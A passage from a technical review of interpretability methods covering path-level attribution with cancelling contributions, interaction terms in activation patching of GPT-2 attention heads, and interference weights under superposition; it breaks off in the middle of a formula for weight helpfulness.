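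### Giving every path a value

Researchers could find head 10.7 because its total contribution is clearly negative. If a component's large positive and negative paths nearly cancel, a method that scores whole components would rank it as unimportant. Liu and colleagues designed Complete Path Contribution to detect such cases.

The method compares the real input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It moves the input in a straight line from one to the other, so that at stage α, between 0 and 1, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). Along the way, the output changes by some total amount Δy. The method divides that amount among the paths in three steps:

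1. The total change is the integral, over the whole line, of the rate at which the output changes with α.
2. By the chain rule, that rate is a sum with one term for each path. Each term multiplies the derivatives along the path, meaning how strongly each unit responds to the one before it, by the rate at which the input itself is changing.
3. Integrating each term separately gives one number per path.

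For a path from input x through the hidden units h₁ and h₂ to the output y, the contribution is

C = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h₂)(∂h₂/∂h₁)(∂h₁/∂x)(x − x′) dα

The contributions add up exactly to Δy, because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. This holds for nonlinear networks too, since the derivatives are recomputed at every point on the line. In a transformer, these derivatives include one head's effects on where another attends, which the frozen sum of the first section leaves out.

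Liu and colleagues define the contribution of any part of the network as the sum over the paths that run through it. However you sort the paths into groups that don't overlap, the group totals add up to the same Δy. This is their completeness theorem, and it applies at every level. Every path through an ordinary layered network passes through exactly one neuron in each layer, so the contributions of the neurons in any layer sum to Δy. Several older measures are special cases. Summing the paths that start at one input gives Integrated Gradients, a common way of scoring inputs. Summing the paths that pass through one channel of an image network gives the measure used in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026).

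Because the totals agree at every level, the gross can be compared directly across levels. However, the theorem does not show that each path gets the right share, since other ways of dividing Δy would also add up. In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral. The main experiment used 64 steps, and the error was well under 1% of the output change.

The baseline also affects which cancellation the method can detect. A unit whose activation stays the same along the line gets a contribution of zero, however much it writes to the output. A measure that starts from a neutral input would therefore leave out most of the constant mass that Oskin found, so the cancellation that Liu and colleagues find comes from parts of the network that respond to the input and is harder to dismiss as constant upkeep.

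### A unit with two live paths and no net effect

The toy network from the first section computes d = a + b − ab, where a unit c receives both inputs and computes the product. With a baseline where both inputs are 0, the inputs at stage α are αa and αb. The direct path from a contributes a. On the path from a through c, the output changes by −αb per unit change in the first input, which changes at rate a as α increases. The contribution is therefore the integral of −αab from α = 0 to 1, which is −ab/2. The path from b through c also contributes −ab/2, by symmetry.

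| Path | Contribution | When a = 1 and b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a directly to d | a | 1 |
| a through c to d | −ab/2 | −1 |
| b through c to d | −ab/2 | −1 |
| b directly to d | b | 2 |
| Total | a + b − ab | 1 |

When b is 2, the two paths from a cancel for any value of a. The unit is active and each of its paths moves the output, but a score for the whole unit would be the same as if nothing in the network used it.

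The contribution, −ab/2, is also the average of the results of the two removal tests in the first section. The effect of the path from a through c, measured as the output with the path minus the output without it, is −ab if the other path through c is intact and 0 if that other path is already gone. Liu and colleagues note that in this network the contribution equals the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a player's effect over every possible combination of the other players. They also say that the two may differ in other nonlinear networks.

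Whether a unit counts as silent depends partly on the measure. One test is to remove the whole unit. With a = 1 and b = 2, setting a to zero raises the output from 1 to 2, so a matters by this test. Removing a has no effect only when b is 1, where the contribution of a is a half. Either measure can be zero even when two paths are still active.

### A silent neuron in an image classifier

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a trained classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They chose a neuron in the first hidden layer that was often active and usually important, but whose activation poorly predicted its contribution. On images of a 3, this neuron adds almost nothing to the logit for 3, although it consistently lowers that logit on images of other digits.

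Each path from this neuron to the output passes through one neuron in the second hidden layer and one in the third, which gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths. Their total is small because strong paths cancel, not because all the paths are weak. The positive and negative totals were nearly equal, and each was about as large as in cases where the neuron has a big net effect, such as on the logits for 8 and 9.

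They chose this neuron because it was unusual, so they also surveyed all 128 neurons in the layer, across the ten digits and ten logits. Some small totals came from many weak paths, and others remained after strong paths cancelled. The ratio of gross to net was about three times as high for paths as for the connections from a neuron to the next layer. The result was similar in three networks trained from different random starts.

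A finer division always shows at least as much cancellation, because when a number is split into signed parts, the absolute values of the parts add up to at least the absolute value of the number. Only the size of the increase, a factor of three, is an empirical finding. For the same reason, Oskin's ratio of opposing mass to net, measured over single components, cannot be compared directly with a ratio measured over paths.

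The strongest evidence that the two opposing totals are real comes from intervening on the network. For each combination of digit and logit, Liu and colleagues patched all of the neuron's positive paths at once with their baseline values, then all the negative ones, then all 16,384. Each time, the output changed by close to the amount that the contributions predicted. So removing the negative paths allows the positive effect they were offsetting to show up in the output. They also patched the 100 strongest paths one at a time, while resetting random selections of the other neurons in the layer. A path's contribution was close to the effect of patching it in the intact network, but that effect often varied considerably depending on which other neurons were reset.

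### The retina and a vision transformer

The idea that opposing signals are useful is much older in neuroscience. In some cells in the retina, inhibition serves to cancel excitation wherever the light is uniform, so the cells respond only at edges, where the light changes.

Liu and colleagues applied their method to a small network that predicts how 36 mouse retinal cells respond to natural films. Each of its two hidden layers has 16 channels, which stand for cell types, so each predicted response is a sum over 256 paths. For one cell, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones, and became active when excitation peaked. The researchers suggest that inhibition shapes the timing of the response instead of constantly suppressing it. Across all 36 cells, the combined size of excitation and inhibition was a median of 6.2 times the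 net, and inhibition made up 45% of it.

In the same example cell, three of the 256 paths were enough to reproduce the receptive field (the pattern of light and dark that drives the cell at a given moment) with a correlation of 0.95. There are three reasons for caution. Correlation ignores the overall strength of a pattern, so the three paths could match the field's shape well and still give the wrong size of response. This cell also has less cancellation than most, since its gross is about 3 times its net. And the network is only a rough model of the eye, since its predictions for this cell correlate at 0.57 with the recorded activity.

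They also tested a vision transformer that classifies photographs. They chose two of its layers and sorted the paths by whether they passed through one of the 12 heads in each layer or bypassed the heads along the residual stream. Paths through a head in both layers contributed little overall, which is consistent with the small effect of virtual heads that Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer language model. But within that small total, positive and negative contributions were often similar in size, and groups of head pairs acted together in patterns that changed strength, and sometimes sign, between images of the same object. The researchers do not claim to know what these patterns do. The results are evidence that opposing paths occur in a transformer, but not that the opposition serves a purpose.

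### Finding the strongest paths

A network with twelve hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 10²⁸ paths from input to output, so nobody can list them and pick out the largest. Liu and colleagues use a search that finds the k strongest without examining the rest:

1. Working backward from the output, it records for each neuron, at each step of the integral, the largest factor by which any route onward to the output could multiply a signal.
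2. Working forward from the input, it keeps a queue of partial paths. For each one, it multiplies the size of the product so far by the recorded factor at every step and adds up the results. No completion of that partial path can have a larger contribution than this limit.
3. It takes the partial path with the highest limit, extends it to every neuron in the next layer, and returns the results to the queue. A finished path goes in with its actual size.
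4. When a finished path reaches the front of the queue, it is the strongest one left, because nothing else in the queue could exceed it.

Suppose a partial path has products of +2 and −1 at two steps, and the largest onward factors are 3 and 5. Any path that extends it can have an absolute size of at most 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. If the search has already found a finished path of size 12, it can return that path without extending this one. The search ranks by absolute size, so strong negative paths are as likely to appear as strong positive ones.

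On the twelve-layer network, the search found the strongest 100,000 paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. A simpler search, which keeps only the most important connections layer by layer, had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested to include all the strongest ones. When it kept the most important neurons instead, it had to list about 10,000 times as many. This is a practical reason not to choose paths by first choosing components.

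### Few paths, but by which count

A neuron can have thousands of cancelling paths and still have a short explanation, because a few of those paths can determine most of its pattern of effects. For the silent digit neuron, Liu and colleagues report that the share of paths needed to rebuild its effect on the outputs was about 100 times smaller than the share of downstream neurons needed. The paths they kept matched the neuron's pattern of effects with a cosine similarity of 0.9, though cosine similarity also ignores overall strength.

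A smaller share of the paths can still be as many items as a larger share of the neurons, or more. There are 64 times as many paths as neurons downstream of this neuron, so a share 100 times smaller is roughly the same number of items. In the whole network, fewer than 0.1% of the 1.6 billion paths cover half of the output change, which is up to 1.6 million paths. Covering half with neurons takes about 10% of a layer, or about 13 neurons. The set of paths is small enough for a person to read through only in the retina model, which has few paths to begin with.

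### Baselines and language models

A path's contribution depends on the baseline, because the method explains the change from the baseline input to the input being studied. Liu and colleagues compared black, grey, white and average images as baselines for the silent neuron. Its positive and negative totals changed little, and the lists of strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80%, but its small net contribution varied. On a few images, nearly all the paths changed sign between two baselines. This happened when the neuron's activation on the image was higher than on one baseline and lower than on the other. In the retina model, the median ratio of gross to net was 6.2 with an average image as the baseline and 8.2 with a grey one. Sentences have no obvious equivalent of a black image, so the choice of baseline could matter more for them.

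Liu and colleagues did not test a language model. Memory is one obstacle, since the neuron-by-neuron derivatives between just two layers of GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already used a mathematically equivalent measure on LSTMs, an older type of language model, in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They traced how the subject's number, singular or plural, reaches the verb, and which paths carry interference from other nouns. That work and a later extension to BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, used the measure to rank paths and follow information. According to Liu and colleagues, neither used it to measure how much the paths cancel.

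## The view that a path has no effect of its own in a nonlinear network

Liu and colleagues assign each path a number, and these numbers add up to the change in the output. Other researchers argue that in a nonlinear network no such number can describe a path by itself, because what the path does depends on what arrives by other paths. If they are right, an explanation that lists every number could still mislead, because each number changes when the others change.

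*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* gives the fullest statement of this argument. It applies causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods common in epidemiology, to transformers. These methods estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. A medical researcher might use them to estimate how much of a drug's effect on survival comes from its side effects. In a transformer, the cause is a change of prompt, the mediator is a component such as an attention head, and the outcome is the logit difference.

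### Four runs of the model

The analysis uses the four runs that the first section described, on an original prompt, O, and an altered prompt, A. Write Y(O, A) for the logit difference when the network runs on the original prompt but the component has the value it takes on the altered one. The first letter gives the prompt for everything around the component, and the second gives the prompt for the component itself. The parts that come after the component recompute from whatever reaches them. In this notation, the runs are:

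| | Component's value from O | Component's value from A |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings run on O | Y(O, O), a normal run | Y(O, A), noising |
| Surroundings run on A | Y(A, O), denoising | Y(A, A), a normal run |

The gain from denoising is the pure indirect effect:

pure indirect effect = Y(A, O) − Y(A, A)

The loss from noising is the total indirect effect:

total indirect effect = Y(O, O) − Y(O, A)

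The interaction, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call INT, is the total indirect effect minus the pure one:

INT = Y(O, O) − Y(O, A) − Y(A, O) + Y(A, A)

If the component had the same effect in any surroundings, the gain and the loss would be equal and INT would be zero. The full effect of changing the prompt, Y(O, O) − Y(A, A), is the sum of the pure indirect effect, INT, and the pure direct effect, Y(O, A) − Y(A, A), which measures the effect of changing only the surroundings.

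The names vary between fields. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, a statistics paper, uses the terms "pure" and "total". Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising quantity the "natural indirect effect", which the computer scientist Judea Pearl used in 2001 for the denoising quantity. Two papers can therefore report different quantities for the same head under the name "natural indirect effect".

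Researchers usually score components by noising, so most published scores include the interaction (INT) without showing it separately. Denoising leaves INT out under Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own definitions, so their claim that it has been present in every activation patching study is too strong.

### An OR gate and an AND gate

Suppose a component and its surroundings each have the value 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and a logic gate combines the two values to produce the output.

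| Gate | Y(O, O) | Y(O, A) | Y(A, O) | Y(A, A) | Pure indirect effect | INT | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

In the OR gate, the component alone is enough to produce a 1, so denoising attributes the full effect to it. The surroundings alone are also enough, so noising attributes no effect to the component. In the AND gate, restoring the component has no effect while the surroundings still carry a 0, but removing it changes the output from 1 to 0.

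Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising finds all the parts of an AND gate, and denoising finds all the parts of an OR gate. They expect both structures in real transformers. A head and an earlier head it depends on behave like an AND gate, and redundant heads working in parallel behave like an OR gate.

An invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the AND case. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the altered prompts are random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because the word at the second position is still random. Restoring the neuron brings back the whole behavior, because its original value already reflects both words. With denoising, the measured effect of a late component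 therefore includes everything that the network computed to produce its value.

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example from Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates some proteins in the body, and the drug and the proteins then attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the active proteins work alone, so the drug's direct effect and its indirect effect through the proteins are both zero. The drug still works, but its whole effect comes from its interaction with the proteins.

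Liu and colleagues' toy network, d = a + b − ab, is an OR gate when its inputs are 0 or 1. With both inputs at 1, their method gives the unit a total contribution of ½, halfway between its pure effect of 1 and its total effect of 0. For an AND gate, d = ab, the method also gives ½, halfway between a pure effect of 0 and a total effect of 1. The method divides the interaction equally between the two inputs so that the contributions add up, but the unit's single score is then the same for an input that is enough by itself and one that is useless by itself. The separate path contributions from the previous section would show the difference.

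### The route around every component

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that every component meets the condition for interaction, not just the few that gates like these might affect, because the residual stream carries information around each one. An attention head's bypass consists of the stream that enters its layer and the output of the other heads in that layer. An MLP's bypass is the stream that it reads. In models that run attention and the MLP side by side, such as Pythia, a head's bypass also includes the MLP's output. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the component's output and its bypass.

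In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) studied the same structure in general causal models. They asked when controlled experiments can reveal the effect along some causal paths but not others. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients with pneumonia may take antibiotics, and patients with headaches may take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all directly affect survival, but headaches do not.

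Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as often as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia then needs two values at once. Its own effect on survival must be based on the pneumonia a patient would have with AZT, but its effect on antibiotic use must be based on the pneumonia the patient would have without AZT. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a "recanting witness" because its value differs between paths, like the account of a witness who changes their story. The same question about painkillers doesn't raise this problem, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so we can treat the headaches as though the patient had not taken AZT. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the rule as allowing only one treatment value for each edge that leaves the treatment.

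Avin and colleagues proved that if there is a recanting witness, experiments cannot in general determine the effect along the chosen paths. Their proof uses two imaginary populations:

- In one population, the treatment changes an intermediate variable in everyone, from 0 to 1 in a third of people and from 1 to 0 in the rest.
- In the other, it changes the variable in only a third of people, from 1 to 0.

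In both populations, two thirds of untreated people have a 1 and one third of treated people do. No experiment on this variable can distinguish the populations, because nobody can be both treated and untreated.

In a transformer, the residual stream entering a layer is a recanting witness for every component in that layer. During noising, this stream affects the output through the noised component as if the prompt were A, and around it as if the prompt were O. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that noising isolates what a component does.

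The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a patient can't both take and not take a drug, but the same network can run on both prompts. An experimenter can record every value and send the value from either prompt along any edge. All four runs can be computed exactly, and denoising gives exactly the effect along the paths through the component while the bypass keeps its altered value. The problem in a transformer is that this effect depends on which value the bypass holds. In a linear network the choice of bypass value doesn't change the effect, and Avin and colleagues note that linear models are also an exception to their result.

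### The interaction as a product

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what controls the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in its bypass. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ measures the curvature of the later computation, averaged over all the points between the four runs. Curvature here means how much the effect of moving the stream in one direction depends on how far it has already moved in another. Suppose the stream is one-dimensional and starts at 0, the component adds 1, the bypass adds 3, and the later computation squares the result. The output is 16 with both additions, 9 with only the bypass, 1 with only the component, and 0 with neither. The interaction is 16 − 9 − 1 + 0 = 6, which equals the curvature of the squaring function (2) times the component's 1 times the bypass's 3.

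The product is zero if either the component or the bypass does not change between the prompts. It is also zero if the later computation handles the two changes separately and adds the results. This happens in the linear case from the first section, and in nonlinear computations where the component and the bypass feed different neurons.

The formula requires smooth functions, so the proof covers the softmax, layer normalisation and the usual smooth activation functions. It does not cover the neuron in the first section, which passes on only what exceeds 1.5, because that function has a kink. The definition by four runs still works there and gives 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5 when two inputs each deliver 1.

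The interaction depends on the product of δ_M and δ_B. If a researcher picks prompts that are half as far apart, so that δ_M and δ_B both halve, the interaction falls to about a quarter and the pure effect to about half. The interaction's share of the measured effect therefore shrinks as the prompts get closer.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested one factor of the product on six heads in GPT-2 small. They moved each head's patched value gradually from its original value to its altered one and kept everything else fixed. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the change, as the formula predicts if the curvature stays about the same. Their figures for single heads also fit the idea that the interaction depends on what comes after the head. In the name-task circuit of Wang and colleagues, the three heads in the last layer, which are followed only by one MLP and the final normalisation,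 have interactions of about 0.02 or less, while two heads in layer 9 have interactions of −2.3 and −1.6.

### How far the two effects disagree

To see whether the interaction matters in practice, the researchers ranked every attention head by its average pure effect and by its average total effect. They compared the two rankings with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

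| Task | How the altered prompt differs | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name task | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Name task | Unrelated names replace all the names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name task | Unrelated names replace all the names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Predicting a later year | The starting year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
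| Predicting a later year | The starting year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The correlation falls as the prompts get further apart, as expected from the product formula. The name task is the best evidence because only the alteration changes, while the model and the task stay the same. The lowest correlations should be read with some caution, because a rank correlation counts every head equally, including the many with effects so close to zero that their order means little, and larger models have more heads.

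But the disagreement also affects the most important heads. The table shows some results for the name task with unrelated names, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. Rank 1 is the most helpful of the model's 144 heads.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Pure effect | INT | Total effect | Rank, pure | Rank, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
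| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | Steers the name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction head | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Records the previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.6 copies the right name to the output, yet noising it raises the logit difference, so by that test it would count as one of the most harmful heads in the model. Head 8.6 is near the bottom of one list and at the top of the other. Head 10.7 is last in both, so for some heads the choice barely affects the conclusion.

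The pure effect also varies across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than the absolute value of its average for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit.

Compiled models behave very differently. Tracr turns a short hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use such models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in 129 of these models and found it was practically zero (below 0.00001) for every component and prompt pair in 99 of them. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

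Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass therefore interact only if a later operation combines them, such as by comparing two counts. A method that handles each component separately can do well on most Tracr programs and still fail on a trained model.

### Interactions among sets of components

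A researcher who has scored each part of a circuit separately usually goes on to patch the parts together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a whole set is

joint effect = sum of the total indirect effects + sum of the cross-interactions

The separate scores leave out all the cross-interactions between components. There is one cross-interaction for every pair in the set, one for every group of three, and so on up to the whole set. Three components have four such terms, and the 26 heads of the name-task circuit have about 67 million.

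For two components, the cross-interaction is the change in one component's effect when the other is already patched. In the logic gates, its sign is opposite to INT's. In the OR gate, patching either input alone changes nothing and patching both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. In the AND gate, patching either input or both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1.

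Both signs occur among the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on the year task. Patching MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and patching MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but patching both lowered it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, which suggests that the functions of the two MLPs overlap. MLP 0 and MLP 1 have a cross-interaction of −0.286, as one would expect if MLP 1 uses what MLP 0 computes, because removing MLP 0 then also removes part of what MLP 1 could contribute.

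The effect of the opposing head 10.7 also depends on other heads. Patching it alone raises the logit difference by 1.25, but if head 8.6 is already gone, the same patch raises it by only 0.62. If the name movers are gone, head 10.7 helps slightly, with an effect of +0.27. This fits McDougall and colleagues' account of the head, since without the name movers there is less of a prediction of the right name to suppress. The frozen sum over paths therefore gives the head's negative contribution correctly for the normal run, but it can't predict what the head would do in a smaller circuit.

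*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured such effects for ten heads on the name task by running all 1,024 combinations of patched and unpatched heads. Heads 9.9 and 4.11 had separate patching scores close to zero, but their contributions at the level of pairs were 0.59 and 0.46. Running every combination took about 21 minutes on one processor, but each additional head doubles the number of combinations, so the method can't cover all 144 heads.

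Measuring the interactions in bulk takes less compute. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use the same kind of decomposition to show how to get the sum of all the interactions between a component and a chosen set without listing them. They measure the component's effect in the intact model, measure it again after removing the set, and take the difference. This needs only four runs, however large the set is, but large interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

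Noising all 26 heads in the name-task circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, noising all 144 heads lowered it less than noising the 26 did.

The other 118 heads explain the gap. Noising them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so they were helping, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised, so they were then pushing toward the wrong name. In the formula, the joint effect is 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52, where −2.52 is the cross-interaction between the circuit and everything else.

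Cancellation alone could not produce this result, because if the 118 heads made fixed contributions, removing them would change the logit difference by the same amount in both cases. Wang and colleagues reported an average logit difference of 3.56 on this kind of sentence. If the model started near that value here, noising all the heads would bring the difference close to zero, with no clear preference between the names, while noising only the circuit would leave the model favouring the wrong name by about 1.2.

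The result matters for any test that patches everything outside a circuit. Such a test noises a very large set of parts at once, so its score includes the interactions among them.

### Ways around the interaction

Researchers can avoid the problem by using prompts that differ very little. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such prompts for exploratory work, and the product formula explains why small differences also make noising and denoising agree. For subject–verb agreement, a researcher could use either method.

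The drawback of close prompts is that patching detects only the parts that respond to the difference between them. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not find the parts that establish that the answer is a country. In the name task, an altered prompt that only swaps the two names still contains a repeated name, and noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the altered prompt uses unrelated names. Close prompts therefore reduce the interaction partly because patching misses the parts that interact.

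Another option is to report the pure effect and omit the interaction. This fails on a different group of heads, the nine early heads that detect the repeated name and pass the information on. Ranking by total effect places all nine in the top 26, but ranking by pure effect keeps only head 5.5 there. The altered prompt has no repeated name, so this mechanism has nothing to work on when an experimenter restores one of these heads alone. Pure effects do better with some backup heads, which noising undervalues because their work overlaps with that of other heads.

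The word "pure" is also misleading because it suggests that this is the component's own effect, when the label depends on which prompt the researcher calls the original. If the prompts are swapped, the old total effect becomes the new pure effect and the old pure effect becomes the new total effect, both with their signs reversed. INT stays the same. When the two prompts are equally natural, as when the names swap, nothing about the network determines which effect should be called pure. This supports the claim that a component has no effect of its own more strongly than the terminology of Vaidyanathan and colleagues does.

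Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, take a third approach and average over many contexts. They patch varying sets of components while holding varying sets of later components at their normal values, so that the later ones can't respond to the patch. In GPT-2 small, the name movers as a group scored 0.14 under ordinary noising and 1.16 under this average. The higher score agrees better with what these heads are known to do, but it still depends on how often the method picks each set to patch and each set to hold fixed.

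### Interaction as information

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose reporting the interaction rather than removing it, because its size and sign show when a component's score depends on context. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argued in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that epidemiologists were wrong to treat the corresponding term as a nuisance.

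Ikram and VanderWeele's clearest example compares two kinds of damage. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but it heals if the reflux stops. The inflammation causes cancer only while the reflux continues, so the effect is an interaction. Heavy radiation damages the gonads permanently, and the damage causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so the effect is pure. A doctor would want to know which kind of damage a patient has, because stopping the exposure helps only with the first kind.

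In the name-task circuit, the combination of pure effect and INT separates several groups of heads:

- Name movers and the backup heads most like them generally have a positive pure effect and a negative INT. They are useful alone but less needed when the rest of the circuit is working.
- The early heads that detect the repeated name have a pure effect near zero and a positive INT. They matter only when other heads can use what they supply.
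- The negative name movers have a negative pure effect and a positive INT. They lower the logit difference, but the rest of the circuit reduces the harm.

These patterns are evidence that the interaction reflects real differences between heads, because Wang and colleagues had already assigned the heads' roles by other means. The evidence is limited, though, because the name-task circuit has unusually distinct groups of heads. The researchers warn that in a model whose heads each do several jobs, the interaction would mix those jobs together and be hard to interpret.

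A head's INT also doesn't show which other parts it interacts with. The effects of three backup heads barely change when the name movers are gone, even though their negative INT suggests that they duplicate the name movers. The early detecting heads and the negative name movers both have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with heads such as 8.6 have opposite signs.

Measuring INT takes little compute compared with testing combinations of components. All components share two normal runs, and each one also needs one noising run and one denoising run, so checking all 144 heads takes 290 runs for each pair of prompts. These runs are enough to flag the heads whose scores depend on context, but finding which other heads supply that context still requires patching heads together.

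## The view that the units of description are at fault

The interactions in the previous section are between attention heads, and a head can do several unrelated jobs. Some researchers think this causes much of the difficulty. If a unit mixes several jobs, so does every path through it, and some of the measured cancellation and interaction comes from how the network was divided into units. But better units might not be enough, because even between well-chosen units, a trained network seems to have many connections that serve no purpose. Each one adds a term to the sum over paths that other terms have to outweigh.

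### Why a small space produces stray connections

A feature is a property of the text that a network represents, such as whether the text is in Chinese. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This works because only a few features are present at once. However, the directions for different features cannot all be perpendicular, so writing one feature into the residual stream also writes a little of many others.

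Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study this in a small network trained to restore a list of features after compressing it into fewer dimensions. In one setting, the network arranges the features in groups of five, with the directions in each group evenly spaced around a circle. The virtual weight between two features in a group depends on the angle between their directions. If all the directions have length 1, the weight is 1 from a feature to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two.

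Suppose each output passes on only the part of its input above 0.31. If feature 1 is present alone, its output is 0.69 and the others are zero, so the stray connections don't affect the outputs. If features 1 and 3 are present together, each receives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is below the threshold. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Only feature 2 then has a nonzero output, although it is absent. If features rarely occur together, the benefit of fitting five of them into two dimensions outweighs these errors.

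If two layers both hold their features in superposition, the weights between those features are in superposition too. Even with exactly the right features, a researcher would still find virtual weights between unrelated ones, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights. The term refers to single connections, whereas interference between paths is about how the paths' effects combine.

There are two main ways to define an interference weight. One compares the network's weights with those it would have if its features did not have to share space, and counts the difference as interference. The other removes each weight in turn and counts it as interference if the loss falls or stays the same. When Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network from different random starts, only the useful weights agreed between the copies. In a more complex toy network, the useful and interference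 weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

Larger models show signs of the same problem. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 features from an 18-layer language model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Such a weight probably never affects anything, although the two features could be active together in text outside the sample.

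### A one-layer model written out as virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a real but very small transformer, which they trained on English text and computer code. It has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has no layer normalisation, so the sum over paths is not divided by a normalising factor.

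They replaced the MLP with a transcoder with 4,096 features, and kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction that they did not score. They then multiplied out the matrices between every pair of units, where the units are the 4,096 vocabulary tokens, the 1,024 text positions, the transcoder's features and the output logits. The resulting weights fall into six families. OV is the part of an attention head that determines what it copies, and QK is the part that determines where it attends.

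| Family | What each weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | A token or position to an output token, directly | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→Features | A token or position to a feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | A feature to an output token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | A token or position to an output token, through one head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens→OV→Features | A token or position to a feature, through one head | 83.9 million |
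| QK | Two tokens or positions, to set one head's attention score for the pair | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. The expansion comes from the same small matrices, so it adds no information. It only shows every connection those matrices imply, whether or not the model needs it.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether or not the change is an improvement:

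effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Varₚ(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here a contains the amount the weight adds to each logit, p contains the model's probabilities for the next token, and E is the average over a large amount of text. Varₚ(a) is the variance of a, counting each token in proportion to its probability. A weight that raised every logit equally would have zero variance and zero effectiveness, because it would not change the probabilities. The formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without the weight.

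For a weight that feeds a single logit j, the formula reduces to

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the weight's source. A large weight scores low if its target is implausible whenever its source is active. For example, a weight of 2 whose target has a probability of 0.001 scores about 0.002 when s is 1. A weight of 0.2 whose target has a probability of 0.5 scores 0.005, which is 2.5 times as much from a weight a tenth of the size.

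Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the experimenters remove the weight, so it is positive if the weight improves the predictions. For weights that feed a logit, it has an exact formula:

helpfulness(w) = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j is the correct token)]

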